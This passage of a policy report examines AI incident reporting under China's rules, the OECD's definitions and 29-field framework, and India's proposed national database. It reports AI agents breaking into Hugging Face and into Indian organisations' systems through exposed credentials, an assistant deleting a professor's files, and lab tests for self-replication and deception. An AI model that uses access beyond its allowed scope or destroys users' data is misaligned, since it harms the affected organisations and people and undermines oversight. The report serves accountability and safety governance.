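| Other network operators | 4 hours | The provincial office of the CAC | The provincial office informs the national CAC within 1 hour |

Central government agencies have their own reporting procedure. An earlier draft of the measures gave ordinary operators only one hour to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. Operators that fail to report face penalties under existing laws, because the measures don't include their own scale of fines.

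Lawyers disagree about whether minor incidents must be reported. Mayer Brown, Morgan Lewis and Mondaq all say the duty starts at the "relatively major" level. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* treats the deadlines as applying to incidents of every severity. The narrower reading has more support and is easier to put into practice, since reporting every small fault within four hours would overwhelm the provincial offices.

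A four-hour deadline is far shorter than California's usual 15 days. A company will often not know the cause of a failure by then, so its first report will be more useful for containing the damage than for learning from the failure.

### Which AI failures the measures cover

*China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), by the law firm CMS, gives a typical example in which hackers break into a company's network, steal customer information and publish it. The duty to report would also apply if the hackers got in by tricking the company's AI agent, provided the damage was serious enough. If an AI developer's agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim would have to report a serious break-in, but it is less clear that the developer would have to report its part.

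The Hangzhou chatbot's bad advice probably falls outside the measures because, although a patient suffered lasting harm, nobody broke into a network, stole data or interrupted a service. The theft of $4,000 through the bank's payment agent involved an attack, but one customer's loss is far smaller in scale than the example involving a million people's data. A developer that finds a dangerous ability during testing has no incident to report either, because nothing has yet happened to a network.

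Other texts fill part of this gap. The Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but bad medical advice is not necessarily illegal. TC260's 2024 framework contains the broadest reporting advice in China. It asks service providers to promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities of any severity, but it is voluntary. The strictest reporting deadlines apply to a narrower group of events.

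### What companies promise and publish

Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). In early 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at a summit in France and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a more specific guide to extreme risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from frontier models. A developer that uses it examines where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. The developer then compares the results with two thresholds, a yellow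 line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk.

For example, a laboratory might test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. It could set the yellow line at completing some of the steps and the red line at completing all of them without help. A model below the yellow line could go into routine use while the laboratory continued to monitor it. Researchers have applied the framework to seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems. Chinese developers are not legally required to adopt the framework.

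Outsiders can rarely check what Chinese developers do. The analyst Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. The incident reporting measures don't change this, because they require reports to the authorities but not public disclosure.

Colville looked for incidents in the laboratories' technical papers and found reports of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and of some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent that escaped a properly secured environment or attacked an outside organisation. Such incidents may not have happened in China, or they may have happened without anyone publishing them.

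Z.ai's experience suggests that state rules can also reduce disclosure. The company published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said that all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that future findings will appear through state databases. Keeping an unfixed flaw secret can protect users from attackers, but this is a weaker reason for withholding flaws that are already known.

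### Strict regulation or content control?

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point to numerical pass marks, compulsory filing and four-hour deadlines, all of which Australia's guidance lacks. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public can't skip safety testing to save money, and regulators can compare the company's results with a published threshold. TC260 also revises its framework every year, so the system keeps some of the speed that supporters of voluntary guidance value.

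Critics reply that these rules are strictest where they protect the state. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs having less influence. The chatbot standard fits that account. At least 400 of the 1,130 questions with a prescribed subject concern socialist core values, compared with 20 on harm to people's health. The standard does not list loss of control or help with biological weapons among its 31 types, although TC260 warns of both in its framework.

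Besides censorship, the standard covers discrimination, privacy, trade secrets and medical accuracy, which also concern regulators elsewhere. Officials who have learned to test models for forbidden political content could use much the same method, with different questions, to test for dangerous knowledge. The government has not yet made frontier risks a compulsory part of this testing.

China is less strict on those risks than California, whose reporting law already covers some of them. According to Concordia AI, the mention of AI in China's revised Cybersecurity Law is a signal of policy but creates no new binding obligations for developers.

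The framework's main audience is also uncertain. TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a day after the release of version 3.0, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it while calling for global safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic regulators and developers, because the first version had led to domestic standards and TC260 released both versions at a Chinese cybersecurity event. That makes the warnings about loss of control a better guide to future rules than they would be in a purely diplomatic text.

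The secrecy is harder to defend as a safety measure. If the hospital in the invented country used a Chinese model, the country's health ministry could not see incident reports that the developer had sent to the CAC. Other Chinese developers might not learn from the reports either, unless officials passed on the lessons.

New legislation could change the balance. Chinese experts' draft AI laws, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026, are only proposals. In November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers will have no new duties until the government turns those promises into rules.

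## What counts as an AI incident, and what should a report contain?

China's reporting deadlines apply to network incidents, so they probably don't cover a chatbot's bad medical advice. The OECD instead bases its definitions on harm. It published them in 2024 for governments to use in their own rules, and in early 2025 it added a standard set of fields for reports. It also runs the incident monitor that supplied the counts in the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

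### From hazard to disaster

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
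- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The OECD also has terms for more severe cases, which the hospital's triage chatbot can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident | The chatbot suggests a cream that would worsen a rash, and a pharmacist stops the sale |
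| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | The chatbot suggests an antacid for chest pain, and a nurse calls an ambulance in time |
| Incident | Leads to harm | The patient uses the cream and the rash gets worse |
| Serious incident | Leads to death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The woman with chest pain stays at home and her heart suffers lasting damage |
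| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | During an epidemic, the chatbot tells thousands of urgent patients across the country to stay at home |

An event counts as a disaster when a community cannot cope with it using its own resources, so the same failure might be a disaster in a small island state but not in a large country.

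The OECD wrote its definition of a serious incident to align with the EU's AI Act, but the two differ on rights. The text the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 covers any breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, while the OECD's definition covers only serious breaches. A country that copied the OECD's wording might therefore receive fewer reports about discrimination or privacy. The OECD leaves each government to decide what "serious" means.

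### Four hard cases

A near miss counts as a hazard, but people can disagree about whether harm was avoided or only repaired. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* added an entry about William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Anthropic's Claude deleted his syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes during a routine editing task, and he later recovered the files. The monitor's software classed the event as an incident because the deletion had damaged his property. Someone with a stricter definition of harm would call it a hazard, because he lost nothing permanently. Perset and Aranda list reversibility among the dimensions of harm but set no rule for when a repaired loss stops counting as harm. A government that wants reports of incidents but not of hazards would have to write that rule itself.

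Harm can also be spread thinly over many people. Suppose an electricity company's AI billing system overcharges five million customers by 40 cents each, or $2 million in total. The OECD sets no minimum loss, so this is an incident, and Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. But hardly anyone will report a loss of 40 cents, so the harm may stay hidden until the company or a regulator adds up the bills.

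Harm spread thinly across many people is even harder to record when nobody can measure it. The charity ActionAid found that Instagram's recommendation system in Italy quickly suggested misogynistic content to male users, even when they had searched for football. The OECD's monitor lists this as an incident that caused psychological harm to women. The evidence is a pattern across many accounts, with no single victim and no obvious date.

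It may be unclear how many incidents to count, even when each victim suffers serious harm. TIME cited an estimate that xAI's Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If one database recorded this as a single incident and another opened a separate record for each victim, their totals would be impossible to compare.

Deliberate misuse is easier to classify, because Perset and Aranda explicitly include it. Christopher Woolcott, for example, used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million bid to take over Touchstone Exploration, and a British court gave him a suspended prison sentence. The OECD's monitor lists the case as an incident, although ChatGPT may have worked as its developer intended.

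This broad approach helps developers and police spot new kinds of fraud. But the OECD doesn't ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, and Woolcott could have typed the documents himself. As AI becomes ordinary office software, more frauds will involve it. A rising count of incidents could then reflect the spread of AI more than any new danger.

The last case is a dangerous capability that a developer finds during testing, before anybody outside has used the model. For example, a laboratory might discover that its new model can explain how to make a virus more infectious. No harm has occurred, so the discovery can't be an incident. It probably counts as a serious hazard, because hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life and a release could plausibly lead to deaths. The hazard is smaller if the model is on a locked server than if anybody can download it. If the test harms an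 outsider, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the event is an incident.

The word "plausibly" is the weak point, because the OECD attaches no level of probability to it. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists hazards for 12 November 2026 that include a new Israeli cruise missile, a $30 million investment in a German maker of drone software and a US central banker's speech about jobs. If a reporting system accepted hazards this loosely, officials could easily overlook the laboratory's test result. Mandatory reporting would work better with a narrower rule, such as a duty to report any test result above a threshold fixed in advance.

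### The 29 fields

A definition determines which events belong in a database, but investigators also need comparable facts about each event. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project with human editors. It keeps ten fields that appear in at least three of the sources and adds 19 to fill gaps.

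| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | People affected; effects on human rights; related OECD AI principles |
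| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

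Submitters answer many of the questions by choosing from a list, which makes reports easier to compare. For example, they can describe how the AI system relates to the incident by choosing one or more options, such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, misuse or human error. The hospital might list its chatbot as the direct cause of the bad advice and also admit an operator error, because staff had not tested the chatbot on local phrases.

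Surprisingly, the mandatory fields do not include the date, the country or the name of the AI system. A patient who knows only that "the hospital's chatbot" gave bad advice can therefore file a report, but such a report is of little use to a developer trying to find the fault.

Governments can correct this by making more fields mandatory, which the framework allows. The invented country's health ministry could require hospitals to give the product's name and version while still accepting reports from patients who don't know them. It could also add a question about the language of the conversation. Perset and colleagues expect that some countries will want people with privileged access, such as a developer's engineers, to give more detail about causes and remedies. Each country decides how to respond to a report under its own laws, and the framework is meant to complement existing national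 systems.

### Reporting the fake Brad Pitt

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with the story of a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt. According to Observador's *Mulher acreditava estar a namorar com Brad Pitt e foi burlada* (2025), the scam began in February 2023, when Anne, a 53-year-old French woman, received messages from someone claiming to be Pitt's mother. Someone posing as Pitt soon contacted her too, and over a year and a half he sent her poems, AI-generated photographs, audio messages and a copy of his supposed passport. He said that he had kidney cancer and could not pay for treatment because of his divorce. Anne sent the money to an account in Turkey. She realised the truth in the summer of 2024, when photographs appeared of the real Pitt with his girlfriend.

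Later coverage adds details that belong in a report. Anne suffered a psychological crisis and entered a psychiatric clinic, according to Blu Radio's *Mujer creyó en una relación con Brad Pitt, se divorció*. She has filed a complaint against two banks over 18 transfer orders, some labelled as payments for Pitt's kidney transplant, and prosecutors in La Réunion, the French island where she lives, have opened a fraud inquiry (Imaz Press' *Escroquée de 830.000 euros par un faux Brad Pitt, Anne porte plainte*). A man who tracks online scammers traced the suspects to Nigeria, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025).

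An outsider with only these press reports could complete 22 of the 29 fields, at least in part. This table lists the seven mandatory fields first.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Romance scam using AI-generated images of Brad Pitt |
| Description | Scammers posing as the actor persuaded a woman to pay for his supposed cancer treatment |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Intentional misuse |
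| Submitter | Contact details; no connection to the case, knowledge from research |
| Supporting material | Links to press reports and published images |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic and psychological |
| Date of first known occurrence | February 2023 |
| Country | France |
| Organisation | Developer unknown; users were scammers, reportedly in Nigeria |
| Amount of harm | €830,000; one direct victim |
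| Unintended or wrongful use | Yes, impersonation |
| People affected | Consumers |
| Effects on human rights | Possibly, through the use of the actor's identity |
| Related OECD AI principles | Privacy, transparency, safety |
| Industry | Social media, financial services |
| Business function | Other: fraud |
| Link to critical infrastructure | None known |
| Task | Content generation |
| Level of autonomy | Probably none, since the scammers decided what to send |
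| Action taken | Fraud inquiry; nothing known about the AI developer |
| Anything else | 18 transfer orders at two banks |

The severity entry is a judgement. The loss and the stay in a clinic support "serious incident", but another submitter could reasonably choose "incident".

The outsider would have to leave seven fields blank: the system's name and version, its breadth of deployment, its usage rights, any links to its training data or its model, any interaction with other AI systems, and the steps to reproduce the incident. The AI Incident Database's human editors could not identify the tool either, and their entry, *Incident 901*, lists the alleged developer only as "Deepfake technology developers".

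It is also unclear how much of the deception depended on AI. Some of the photographs looked obviously edited, according to Creative Bloq's *This deepfake Brad Pitt scam is a cautionary tale*, so the scammers may have made some of them with ordinary software. Investigators with Anne's original files might find traces of the program that produced them. If they could identify it, its developer could look for the scammers' accounts and other victims, which nobody could do from the mandatory fields alone.

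### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD's monitor fills in some of these fields automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which software collects news and turns it into entries:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
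2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in the same way, using its text. If most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from prominent outlets. It writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as the country, type of harm and people affected.
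5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar. The same model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them or needs its own entry.

The software adds articles to an entry for up to four days after an event. It writes the summary when it creates the entry, so the summary may miss a later arrest, correction or court ruling. It may record articles that appear after the four days as a separate event.

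The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports from the public. Perset and colleagues described the public's reports as a way to test the 29 fields in practice, but in December 2026 the OECD was still developing the process for submitting them.

In mid-November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards, 76 more than a day or two earlier. The OECD's methodology gives a daily average of about 10 in one place and 30 in another, and the recent growth fits the higher figure better. The AI Incident Database is much smaller. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached 1,470 by the end of April, after editors added 109 records in three months. Many were older cases that the editors had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world.

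The OECD's total counts entries rather than separate failures. On 12 November the monitor had two entries about suspected cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean tax accountants' exam. The software can also merge many events into one entry. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Fuel Sophisticated Online Scams in France* (2025) covers Anne's case in half a sentence, alongside fake appeals for victims of the Los Angeles fires and a figure of more than 130,000 online scams in France in 2023.

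Some labels are wrong. An entry about a police warning in Hyderabad describes "significant financial fraud" by hackers using AI agents, yet the software classed it as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. All three language models are now well behind the best available, so the OECD could probably reduce such errors by switching to better ones.

Trends also need careful reading, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is reclassifying older entries, so totals for earlier years may still change. The OECD also notes that incidents and hazards attract more coverage than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen if AI news in general has grown faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are gaining or losing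 attention, though a theme that loses attention may still be causing as much harm as before.

### Why a monitor can't replace a reporting system

The OECD's monitor misses failures that never reach the press, which probably include most near misses. A journalist who covers a failure may be unable to obtain the chatbot's logs or model version. A health ministry with a reporting system can ask the hospital for both and follow up if the answers are unclear. It can also accept confidential reports from staff who would never speak to the press, and warn other hospitals before a story appears. The OECD has no such contact with the people involved and doesn't independently verify the articles it collects.

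A government has to make several choices before it can gain these advantages. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to compare the options, including whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. A poorly designed system may receive very few reports, so a monitor is still useful as a check. A failure that appears in the press but not in the official system is a sign that somebody didn't report it.

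### When two countries describe the same event

Shared fields help officials recognise the same event in two databases and keep similar events apart. Without them, software that matched records by date and amount could count Anne, the victim of the fake Brad Pitt scam, as three people. Her case began in February 2023, but the AI Incident Database dates it to 12 January 2025, when a French television channel broadcast her story, and the OECD's entry is dated 31 January 2025. Her loss appears as €830,000, as $850,000 and, in a National Post headline, as $1.2 million, presumably in Canadian dollars.

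Fortune (2025) reported that two Spanish victims of another fake Brad Pitt scam had lost €352,000 and that police had arrested five people. *The ‘fake Brad Pitt’ romance scam goes to trial in Granada* (García-Trevijano, 2026) describes a scheme led by three Nigerian nationals, with 17 defendants and losses of €314,000. Both probably describe the same case at different stages. Someone who matched records by the actor's name and the suspects' nationality might also merge the Spanish case with Anne's. Something similar has happened in the AI Incident Database, where eight of the 23 articles filed under Anne's case are mainly about scams that used Jennifer Aniston or Owen Wilson.

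The framework's fields for country, date of first occurrence and amount of harm would help to separate these cases, but all three are optional. None of the 29 fields is a reference number that countries could share. Severity is a poor basis for matching reports because each government sets its own threshold, so one may classify an event as an incident and another as a serious incident.

Shared fields matter most when the same product fails in two places. Suppose a hospital in a neighbouring country buys the same triage chatbot, and it mistakes a patient's stroke for a migraine. One ministry files its case under heart disease and the other under neurology. If both record the product's name and version, an official can find the two reports by searching for those details and ask the developer whether the failures have a common cause. A country that designs its own form, as India may do for its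 proposed national database, can still allow such searches if it keeps those fields and requires hospitals and companies to complete them.

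## How would India's national AI incident database work?

Government advisers in India have recommended a national AI incident database four times since 2021, but nobody appears to have built it. For now, companies must report some AI failures to the national cybersecurity agency under 2022 rules, and the telecom regulator has drafted its own reporting rules.

### Four recommendations in five years

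NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, first recommended a national AI incident database in 2021. A government subcommittee repeated the recommendation in January 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident database, invites comments till January 27*. It proposed that only public bodies would have to report at first, while the government would encourage private companies to do so. Reportable events would include malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations and unexpected behaviour. The subcommittee wanted reporting to be confidential and to focus on "harm mitigation, not fault finding".

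Starting with public bodies is practical because a government can give orders to its own departments without passing a law. But private banks, hospitals and phone companies also use AI, and the early data would reveal little about them.

A second committee, which the IT ministry set up in July 2025, wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee wanted reports from public and private organisations, regulators and individuals, and made the incident system a medium-term priority. In January 2026 the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser backed the idea in a white paper. *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (Aryan, 2026) adds researchers and civil society groups to those who would submit reports.

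The database proposed in the white paper is modelled partly on the OECD's incident monitor, according to Zee News' *India proposes Techno-Legal framework for AI governance to balance innovation and risk*. Unlike the monitor, it would depend on people sending in reports.

### What exists in December 2026

The government has set up some of the bodies that would support a database. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the IT ministry created a group to coordinate AI policy between ministries and a committee of experts to advise on technology and policy. In November, the government was still working to make the country's AI safety institute operational. Mint's review of the guidelines' first year covers training schemes, computing power and new rules on deepfakes, but doesn't mention a national incident database. This omission suggests that the government hadn't launched one,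 though a single review isn't proof.

A new AI law could restart the plan. The 2025 guidelines advised against a separate law, but IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in October 2026 that the risks had crossed a "threshold" and required one, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that a draft was in its final stages in November. Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper by early November, but officials were still updating it in early December. They plan to set out general principles and leave the detailed rules to each sector's regulators (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). They do not seem to have said whether the law will cover the database.

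### A central database linked to local ones

The guidelines committee proposed a federated system. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep their own databases, and a national database would collect data from them when needed. All the databases would use the same schema, a list of fields with rules for filling them in.

An analyst could then send one query about a loan-scoring program to the banking and consumer databases, but would find all the cases only if both databases had recorded the program's name. The schema therefore has to be written before the local databases are set up, or somebody will have to convert years of records later.

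The committee also wanted the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation, which would need secure storage. The public would presumably see only part of the database.

The database's main purpose is to help India classify AI risks using evidence from India. Analysts would study what harm occurred, how AI contributed to it, when it usually happened and what caused it. Officials could then decide which uses of AI need stricter safeguards.

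Comparing incident rates requires figures on use as well as reports of failures. If a shopping assistant with 50 million users causes 30 reported incidents and a medical program with 20,000 users causes 10, the shopping assistant has more incidents in total but only 0.6 per million users, compared with 500 per million for the medical program.

The committee made the risk classification a short-term priority and the incident system a medium-term one, so officials would have to write the first classification without the incident data that should inform it. This is manageable if they revise the classification once reports arrive.

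### The IIT Madras framework

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) offers a much more detailed design. Raju and Ravindran both work at the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The framework is a discussion paper with no official force, but Ravindran also chaired the subcommittee that recommended a database in January 2025, so it is a good guide to what the database's supporters have in mind.

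The proposal would put an ombudsman body in charge of the database. This would be a national board within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for expanding AI. The proposal describes the board as independent, but the mission's job is to get more people using AI, so the board might find it awkward to publicise the failure of a system that the mission had paid for.

Full-time analysts would check each report, and editors would remove names and other personal details. A part-time committee of engineers, lawyers and officials would oversee the response to incidents and might have the power to shut down critical services. Experts interviewed for the paper advised starting with a simple collection of incidents. The body could later become a monitor and eventually a regulator.

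Software would gather cases from news stories, court filings and other databases. People would report through four routes, which would open one after another:

| Order | Route | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed community | The database's own staff, and developers and whistleblowers known to them |
| 2 | Mandatory | Developers, providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| 3 | Voluntary | Organisations with lower-risk systems, and individuals |
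| 4 | Citizen | The public, journalists, researchers and civil society groups |

The mandatory route depends on a list of high-risk systems, and India does not have one. The guidelines committee wanted incident data to help produce that list, so the list and the data are each held up by the lack of the other. Raju and Ravindran also recommend mandatory reporting for organisations that use AI in their daily work, which would cover many of the systems they elsewhere leave to the voluntary route.

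Citizens could report in regional languages through a website or WhatsApp. The proposal also includes a free voice line and local helpers for people without smartphones, such as elderly villagers who have to pass a face recognition check to collect their pensions. These are sensible ideas for a country with so many languages, but the people best placed to notice such failures would have to wait until the fourth stage to report them.

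A report would not need proof. Analysts would rank cases by severity and impact, whether or not the sender had attached evidence. Each accepted case would get its own number and a short note with these details:

- what happened, and when
- how severe it was, and whom it affected
- the current status and the first steps to limit the harm

The organisation responsible would then submit a second note on how it detected, analysed and fixed the problem. Analysts would also record which component failed, such as the training data or the model, and which principle of responsible AI was involved. Raju and Ravindran think the OECD's 29 fields capture too little about a system's design and intended use.

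The severity scale needs more work. For physical harm, it rates anything from one to 99 deaths as "severe" and anything from 100 to a million as "catastrophic". The board could hardly use these categories to decide which of two fatal cases to investigate first.

The deadlines are unfinished too. The board would acknowledge a report within "N" days, and the organisation would publish an alert within "M" days and send its response within "M+K" days. The paper suggests borrowing deadlines from existing laws, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a breach of personal data.

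The public database would omit the reporting organisation's name to encourage candid reports. But the organisation would also have to publish an alert about the incident on its own website, so a journalist could quickly match it to the anonymous entry.

### A telecom failure that existing law would miss

Telecoms may get AI incident reporting before the rest of the economy. In 2025 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's technical arm, drafted a standard schema for recording AI incidents. According to Grover's *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (2025), the schema covered AI system failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds that the plan extended to power and energy and included a central database. It is unclear whether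 the centre issued the final standard. Raju and Ravindran call it a draft in one place and a published standard in another.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) released draft guidelines for phone and internet companies on 30 October 2026. Companies would record AI incidents, including those during testing, and rate them on four levels of severity. They would report incidents at the two most severe levels to TRAI, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026). Comments on the draft were due by 4 December.

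A hypothetical case shows the gap that such rules could fill. A mobile operator buys AI software that saves electricity by switching off masts when it predicts few calls. The supplier trained it mostly on data from cities. In a hill district, the software switches off 40 masts from 1 am to 5 am for 11 nights in a row. On the ninth night, a farmer has a stroke, and his family can't call an ambulance for two hours.

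Nobody hacked the operator and no personal data leaked, so neither cybersecurity nor data protection law would require a report. The problem might not show up in ordinary network statistics either. If the operator has 1,000 masts in the state, the failure removes 160 of 24,000 mast-hours a day, or less than 1%.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Would it catch this failure? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
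| CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency | Specified types of cyber incident | No | In force |
| Data Protection Board | A breach of personal data | No | Act passed in 2023 |
| TRAI | An AI incident of high or critical severity | Yes, if rated highly enough | Draft |
| National database | Harm involving AI | Yes, if somebody reports it | Proposed |

Under TRAI's draft, the operator would be accountable for the software even though another company built it. TRAI already supervises phone companies, so it doesn't have to wait for a national ombudsman. Adding AI incidents to existing sector rules is probably the quickest way for a country without a general AI law to start.

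But a telecom regulator sees only telecom failures. If the supplier sold the same forecasting model to an electricity company, a fault there would go to different officials. A national database could connect the two cases.

### The six-hour rule for cyber incidents

Since 2022, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) has required organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Like China's four-hour deadline, this rule mainly helps contain damage, whereas the national database would be for comparing cases over months or years.

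IT ministry sources said in September 2026 that the existing duty covers AI agents that exceed their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the rules (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)). Events the following month exposed a weakness in relying on that duty. An alert of 15 October in CERT-In's *Advisories* describes AI agents that entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents used exposed credentials to read business records that included personal data. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* identifies one of the organisations as an IT services company in Noida and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers of the models.

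None of the affected organisations had noticed these intrusions. CERT-In learned of them because the developers reviewed their own records and told it. A six-hour reporting deadline doesn't help when the victim doesn't know about the intrusion. CERT-In called the disclosures voluntary, so it may not think foreign developers are required to report what their agents do to others.

On 4 November CERT-In published guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems, which apply the six-hour deadline to AI security incidents. According to The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, a compromised model may be reportable, but an ordinary AI error is still not automatically reportable. The mast failure would therefore still fall outside the rule. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In gave no legal basis, start date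 or penalty for the guidelines. The Quint argues that only the six-hour deadline and a duty to keep logs for 180 days have clear legal force, under the 2022 rules.

The guidelines also sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from low to critical. Without a list of high-risk systems, the government could use these levels to decide who must report to the national database. The levels are an imperfect substitute for a list because they rate the consequences of a security breach. The mast software might hold little sensitive data, and so be rated low on that measure, but still leave a district without phones. Organisations also rate their own systems, and The Quint warns that an outside auditor may never check those rated low.

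### Why organisations might stay silent

A private company that reports a failure does the paperwork and risks bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. Raju and Ravindran propose rewarding companies with credits for responding promptly and effectively, and giving contributors a place on a public leaderboard. A leaderboard is unlikely to persuade a company that wants to keep a failure quiet. Access to government contracts would be a stronger incentive.

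Mandatory reporting alone may not solve this either. The Quint reports that by early 2023, less than a year after CERT-In's rule took effect, only 15 entities had reported incidents within six hours. CERT-In said it had no data on overall compliance, so it is unclear how many should have reported. Outsiders can't easily get a newer figure because the government exempted CERT-In from the freedom of information law in November 2023.

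The October disclosures are more encouraging for voluntary reporting, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already under scrutiny for similar break-ins elsewhere and had the staff to search their own logs. A small software firm in Pune may not face that pressure or have staff to do the searching.

Having to report the same incident to several agencies is another deterrent. If attackers trick a phone company's AI assistant into revealing customer records, the company may have to tell CERT-In within six hours and the Data Protection Board within 72. TRAI's draft could add a third report and the national database a fourth. The central bank's committee on AI has also recommended incident reporting in finance. A federated database could reduce the work if every agency accepted the same form and used the same case number. That would require somebody with authority over CERT-In, the regulators and the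 new board, and the coordination group created in April is the obvious candidate. For sectors that have no regulator, Raju and Ravindran would turn to the relevant government department.

Fear of liability will probably be the hardest problem. The guidelines committee wanted people to report "without the threat of penalties", but a guideline can't stop a regulator or a court from using a report. The committee also wanted regulators to enforce existing laws when AI systems break them. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office would use the data for audits and "targeted regulatory interventions". Under the IIT Madras framework, the sector regulator would receive a note on every published incident and could fine the organisation or take its system out of service. Raju and Ravindran list potential plaintiffs in AI lawsuits among the database's intended users.

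The mobile operator's lawyers would probably advise it not to volunteer anything about the masts. Full immunity would go too far, since a reckless company could protect itself by filing a report. Parliament could instead bar regulators and courts from using a report as evidence against whoever filed it, but let them use logs and witnesses they obtained separately. The farmer's family could still sue. They could also complain directly to the operator, because the guidelines committee wanted complaints procedures to stay separate from the incident database.

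## What did the breach of a Medicare portal change in Australia?

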